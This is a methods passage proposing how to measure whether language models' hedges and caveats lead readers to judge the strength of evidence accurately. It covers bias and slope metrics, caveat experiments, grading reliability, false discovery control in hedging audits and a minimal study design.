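Many of the studies so far measured only one part of the path from evidence to belief. The method proposed here is meant to measure the whole path. Its parts come from existing studies, but the combination is untested.

### Average bias and separation

The proposal needs two numbers for each claim, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Reference support, s, comes from a graded review or an expert panel. Reader-inferred support, r, is the average rating of the evidence by people who have read a model's answer. Two measures summarise how r relates to s:

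average bias = mean of (r − s)

separation = slope of the straight line that best predicts r from s

The bias is negative if readers underrate the evidence on average and positive if they overrate it. The slope is how much readers' ratings (r) rise for each unit increase in the strength of the evidence (s). A slope of 0 means the ratings don't rise with the evidence at all. The ideal is a bias of 0 and a slope of 1.

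Here are invented results for four claims:

| Claim | s | r | r − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.555 | −0.058 |

The bias is only about −0.06 because the readers badly underrated claim A and overrated claim D, and these errors mostly cancel out. The slope is found by multiplying each claim's deviation from the average s by its deviation from the average r, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations in s. That gives 0.088 / 0.332, or about 0.26. Claims A and D are 0.75 apart in reference support but only 0.20 apart in the readers' ratings.

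A correlation would hide the problem because it doesn't depend on how steep the line is. The four points here lie almost exactly on a line, so their correlation is 0.998.

Hedging less everywhere wouldn't fix the distortion either. If a developer removed enough hedges to raise every r by 0.06, the bias would almost disappear, but the slope would still be 0.26.

### What to ask readers

Readers could answer the question "How strong is the evidence for this claim?" on a scale from 0 (no useful evidence) to 100 (as strong as evidence gets). Each claim should state the conclusion that the evidence favours, so "vaccines cause autism" would become "vaccines do not cause autism". Otherwise a score of 0 could mean either that nobody has studied the claim or that good studies have refuted it.

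It would also be useful to ask readers how likely the claim is to be true and what they would advise a friend to do. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that responses to these two questions can differ. Six models told researchers whether 40 research questions had already been studied. None of the questions had been, but almost half the answers hedged, often by suggesting that related work had already covered most of the question. Other models that read the answers put the chance of an earlier study only 4 points higher on average than the answering models did. But they advised the researcher to explain what was new after 84% of the answers that didn't plainly call the question open, compared with 23% of those that did. Asking only for a probability would have missed most of this effect.

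Zyskind also asked the answering models for a separate yes-or-no judgement. When the models could search for papers themselves, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Asking a model to grade the evidence separately could show where a distortion enters. If m is the model's own grade, then

r − s = (m − s) + (r − m)

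The first part, s − m, is the model's error in assessing the evidence, and the second, m − r, is the error added by the wording and the reader's interpretation of it. If s is 0.95, m is 0.90 and r is 0.65, the first part is 0.05 and the second is 0.25.

This works only if the model can state a meaningful grade for the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on medical claims and found that the grades they stated were no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal activity did better, although it relied largely on the claims' wording.

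### Changing one caveat

To find out what a particular caveat does, researchers can show some people the answer with it and others the same answer without it. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, used this method for news reports. The further step is to ask experts how much the caveat should change the rating of someone who has read the rest of the answer:

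excess shift = (r with the caveat − r without it) − warranted shift

Suppose the results for two answers look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Exercise and falls | Cannabis and quality of life in insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Most trials had an unclear or high risk of bias | The results fit anything from a slight worsening to a large improvement |
| r without the caveat | 0.82 | 0.55 |
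| r with the caveat | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Readers' shift | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Warranted shift | 0 | −0.35 |
| Excess shift | −0.12 | +0.25 |

Both caveats lower readers' ratings by about the same amount. That drop is too large for the first caveat, because Cochrane's high rating already allows for the risk of bias, and too small for the second.

Researchers should also check whether r moves closer to s. A redundant caveat can move r closer to s by accident if the rest of the answer exaggerates. The same test works for a missing caveat, which researchers can add to the answer.

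### Caveat frequency and matched pairs

Another test, which needs no readers, compares how often a caveat appears with strong evidence and with weak evidence, using the likelihood ratio from the "more research is needed" example. Combined with the slope, it can help locate a problem. If a model adds caveats mostly to weak claims but the slope is still flat, readers may be overlooking or misunderstanding the caveats. If the model adds caveats about as often to strong claims as to weak ones but the slope is steep, readers must be learning about the evidence from something else, such as the verbs or the numbers.

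Evidence-matched pairs, in which both claims have the same graded strength of evidence s, test whether a model treats topics or political sides differently. A claim's residual is the difference between its r and the value the line predicts from s. Any difference between the residuals of two paired claims comes from something other than s.

Small differences in expert agreement (s) are easy to allow for. Suppose readers rate the evidence at 0.80 for the carbon tax claim and 0.62 for the taxi fare claim, while expert agreement is 0.93 and 0.86, respectively. With a slope of 0.26, the difference in agreement explains about 0.02 of the 0.18 gap in ratings. The other 0.16 could be due to chance or prior opinion.

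A variant keeps the question the same and changes the material around it. Zyskind gave models four papers with each unstudied question, then replaced the paper closest to the question with one that shared only its topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the models separately judged the question open in 97% of cases before the change and 91% after. Some of the extra hedging when the close paper was present may have been useful, since a researcher would want to know about that paper.

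### Controls

People have opinions about exercise and cannabis before they ask a chatbot, so a separate group should rate the claims without reading an answer. If the separate group's slope is 0.20 and the slope for people who read the answer is 0.26, the readers have learned very little from it. If the separate group's slope is instead 0.40, the answer has made readers worse at telling strong evidence from weak.

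The baseline ratings also help with prior belief about individual claims. Researchers can include them when they fit the line:

r = a + b × s + c × (rating without an answer)

Here b measures how much readers' ratings follow the evidence among claims that seemed equally well supported before they read the answer. The choice of claims also matters, because if every well-supported claim is familiar and every poorly supported one sounds odd, readers can rate them accurately without learning anything from the answer.

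In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence, so researchers need to control for length. In the caveat test, they can replace the caveat with a neutral sentence of similar length. They can also adjust the slope for the number of words, but they should report the unadjusted slope too. A model may need more words to explain weak evidence, and the adjustment could remove some of that useful information.

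Each topic should include claims of every evidence grade. If all the strong claims were about vaccines and all the weak ones about supplements, the slope could just reflect what people think of those topics.

A slope of 1 may also be unattainable, because ratings on a scale with fixed ends tend to drift towards the middle. Another group could read answers that follow Cochrane's wording and state the grade. The slope of their ratings, say 0.70, would be a more realistic target.

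### Disputed grades

Experts often disagree about the reference grades. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers independently graded the evidence in three reviews. For two of the reviews, agreement on overall quality was 0.44 and 0.18 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the third, the reviewers agreed in 58% of cases. They had particular trouble judging precision. Some gave "low" to any outcome with at least one study and kept "very low" for outcomes with none.

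Random errors in s make the slope look flatter than it is, whereas random errors in r only make it less certain. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, reported a reliability of 0.56 between graders of 160 bodies of evidence. At that reliability, a true slope of 1 would appear as roughly 0.56 if one person graded each claim, and roughly 0.86 if researchers averaged the grades of five people. The errors in s are the same for every model tested on the same claims, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single slope.

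The grades, and therefore s, can only represent what careful graders concluded from the evidence they had, not whether an estimate is true. In the same study, 71% to 76% of the high-grade estimates stayed stable as new studies appeared, depending on the definition of stability. By the strictest definition, 54% of the lowest-grade estimates also stayed stable. This doesn't make the lowest grades wrong, because an estimate can stay stable by luck.

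Ready-made collections of graded claims also need checking. Tayebi Arasteh combined 20,611 claims from several sources, but only 513 have the highest grade. Of these, 396 are medical practices that trials later overturned, labelled by how strong their evidence seemed before those trials. A study that scored models against those labels would penalise a model for knowing about the later trials.

Language models could help experts with the grading. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of evidence in papers about microbes and cancer, and most of their ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. When the models disagreed with the experts, two Gemini models tended to be more lenient and GPT-5 stricter. An error of one level on a four-level scale is a third of the range, which is too large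 for a model to set s without an expert.

### Turning grades into numbers

Cochrane's grades are ranked, but there are no agreed distances between them. In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods* (2015), Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues asked 244 people who produce or use systematic reviews to give, for each grade, the minimum chance that an effect would stay substantially the same as new studies appeared. The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. The researchers had set very low at 0%.

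Suppose claims A to D have the four grades in order. The choice of numbers changes the results even though the readers' ratings stay the same:

| Numbers for high, moderate, low and very low | Average bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 (the example) | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.86, 0.61, 0.34, 0 (minimums from the survey) | +0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 (equal steps) | +0.06 | 0.20 |
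| 0.86, 0.71, 0.60, 0.33 (survey ranges adjusted towards observed stability) | −0.07 | 0.39 |

The bias changes sign, so we can't tell from these data whether readers underrate or overrate the evidence. The slope also varies but stays far below 1.

A better solution is to have experts read each review and answer the same question as the readers, on the same scale. The average of the experts' answers becomes s, and the official grade serves as a check on it.

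### Readers who disagree and models that replace them

People also disagree about how certain a text sounds. When Belem and colleagues validated their certainty judge, agreement between human raters was only about 0.25. If agreement about the strength of evidence is equally low, the average of 20 readers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.87, and the average of 30 about 0.91. But an average can hide a split. If half the readers rate the evidence at 0.95 and half at 0.15, r is 0.55, which is far from every reader's rating. Researchers should also report the spread of the ratings and the share of readers whose ratings are far from s.

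Using language models instead of people would save money, but models often agree with each other more than people do, and that agreement can be misleading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and Nutanong, 2026) compared three human examiners with 26 models on essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. Where the examiners split, none of the 26 models reproduced the minority's marks. A panel of models used in place of human readers could likewise miss the people who misread a caveat.

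Models may also rank claims correctly by certainty but express the wrong level of confidence in them. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that models rank uncertainty phrases in a similar order but assign them different probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method that rewrites answers with hedges from a list whose confidence values come from a group of models. Hedges that match those values could still give people the wrong impression.

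Models are useful for trying out questions and finding confusing answers. Before they replace human readers, they should match the average, slope and spread of people's ratings on a separate set of claims.

### What hedge counts miss

A program can count hedges in thousands of answers, but the count doesn't show what each hedge applies to. Under a grading instruction in *Jagged Judges*, caveats include counterarguments, statements of uncertainty, and qualifications such as "with the exception of". By that rule, "Most children should have the MMR vaccine, with the exception of those with severely weakened immune systems" contains a caveat, even though the exception is well established and leaving it out would be dangerous.

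Liao and colleagues point out that the strength of a claim is separate from the strength of its support, so a weaker claim doesn't necessarily fit the evidence better. A useful count of caveats would record whether each one concerns the evidence, the people it applies to, the model's knowledge, or the reader's safety, and whether the evidence supports the caveat.

Hedge counts are also a poor guide to how strong an argument seems. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) found that the number of hedges explained 0.27% of the variation in rated quality in one collection of arguments, where arguments with more hedges scored slightly lower. In a second collection, arguments with more hedges were slightly more successful.

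### False discoveries in hedging audits

An audit might look for unusual hedging in dozens of combinations of topic, wording and political side, and some will look unusual by chance. Even if a model has no unusual habits, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 tests have a more than 99% chance, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates.

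The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. Suppose an audit tests 100 patterns at the 5% significance level, of which 10 are real, and finds all 10. The other 90 produce 4.5 false positives on average, so about 31% of the reported patterns are false.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested ways to keep this rate low. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for contested topics on which GPT-4o mini answered without hedging. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries:

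| Method | Patterns reported per run | Patterns reproduced | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4o mini about its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Sample a few categories repeatedly | 7.5 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Write new queries in response to earlier answers | 7.5 | 5.2 | 15% |
| Investigate over several rounds with a research log | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14% |
| DISCO, the researchers' method | 12.0 | 11.7 | 1% |

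The last two columns don't match exactly because the estimate allows for the chance that 100 queries will fail to confirm a small but real pattern.

DISCO gives every suspected pattern an e-value, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the gambler makes no profit on average, so large winnings are evidence for the pattern. The method then chooses how many patterns to report. In the basic version of this rule, with K patterns tested and a target false discovery rate of α, it can report the k strongest if each has an e-value of at least

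K / (α × k)

With 30 patterns and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 300, while ten discoveries need an e-value of only 30 each. DISCO doesn't have to fix K in advance, which helps it find more real patterns. A simpler method that tested each pattern separately did about as well on the hedging task (it reported 12.4 patterns, an estimated 2% of them false), but it doesn't guarantee a low false discovery rate.

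### The 33% baseline

The hedging task's criterion for a discovery is more doubtful than its statistics. The auditing model's instructions were to test whether more than 33% of answers on a contested topic contained no hedging words. The stated reason was that a well-calibrated model should hedge at least 67% of the time on such topics, but the instructions included no evidence for that figure.

The right rate depends on the claim. One of the suggested questions was whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation. The public can disagree about such a question even when the research mostly favours one answer, and then a plain answer may be correct. The auditing model chose the topics, and no expert graded the evidence.

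One baseline also doesn't suit every field. Thelwall reports that nearly all articles in most of the eight journals contained hedges, but fewer did in *Electronics* and *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because mathematical results need fewer hedges.

Answer length also affects the result. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a hedging word, a 10-sentence answer has a 35% chance of containing none, and a 20-sentence answer has a 12% chance. The share of shorter answers without a hedging word would exceed the 33% baseline even though the model hedges each sentence equally often. The measure also counts an answer as hedged if it contains a single "often", but not if it says only that "three trials found a benefit and three found none".

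Repeating the test can't correct a poor baseline. DISCO can show that a model leaves out hedging words more than 33% of the time on some topic, but not that this is too often. A better test would compare contested claims with well-supported ones of the same type, using questions phrased in the same way and answers of similar length. The published instructions also cover only missing hedges, so an audit would need a second search for unnecessary ones.

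### A minimum study

A first study could test one model on 48 claims from recent Cochrane reviews, 12 for each grade of evidence. Using one grading system avoids having to compare a Cochrane rating with a poll of economists. The study would pair each claim about a conventional treatment with a claim of the same grade about a complementary treatment, such as a herbal remedy, making 24 pairs.

Five experts would read the reviews and rate the evidence for each claim on the same scale the readers use. They would also judge how much one caveat in each answer should change a reader's rating. If an answer has no caveat, they would choose one that it needs, or leave that claim out of the caveat test. The researchers would ask the model each question three times, in the same form, and divide the readers among the three answers so that one unusual answer doesn't decide the result.

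The study would need four groups of 80 people:

| Group | What they read before rating |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Only the claim |
| Ordinary answer | The model's answer |
| Changed caveat | The same answer with one caveat replaced or added |
| Reference wording | An answer in Cochrane's wording that states the grade |

Each person would rate 12 claims, three of each grade. Getting 20 ratings per claim in every group would take 320 people, and recruiting about 360 would allow for some who fail attention checks.

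The sample size depends mainly on how precisely the study has to measure the slope:

standard error of the slope ≈ spread of r around the line / (√number of claims × spread of s)

If claims differ from the line by 0.15 for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and individual ratings of a claim have a standard deviation of 0.25, averaging 20 ratings reduces the rating error to 0.056, and the two sources of error combine to about 0.16. The values of s in the example have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the standard error of the slope is 0.16 / (6.93 × 0.29), or about 0.08. A measured slope of 0.26 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.42. This interval is narrow enough to show that readers separate strong and weak evidence poorly, but too wide to rank two similar models.

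Adding claims would narrow the margin much more than adding readers. Doubling the number of claims would narrow it from about 0.16 to 0.11, while doubling the ratings per claim would narrow it only to 0.15. A small pilot should check the assumed spreads first.

The other tests would be less precise. After adjusting for people who rate everything high or low, the study could estimate the average effect of changing a caveat to within about 0.04. It could estimate the effect of any single caveat only to within about 0.15. For the 24 matched pairs, the margin would be about 0.09, so the study would not detect a small but consistent difference between conventional and complementary treatments.

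The frequency test needs many more claims. With 24 strong and 24 weak claims, the difference between caveat rates of 40% and 60% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 200 of each, the margin would be about 10 points. The extra claims would need to be graded but not shown to readers.

Before collecting any ratings, the researchers should name the slope, the average bias and the average excess shift as the main outcomes. If they search for other patterns, they should control the false discovery rate and use new claims to confirm any they find. Testing a second model on the original 48 claims would take only 160 more readers, because the baseline and reference-wording groups would not have to be repeated.
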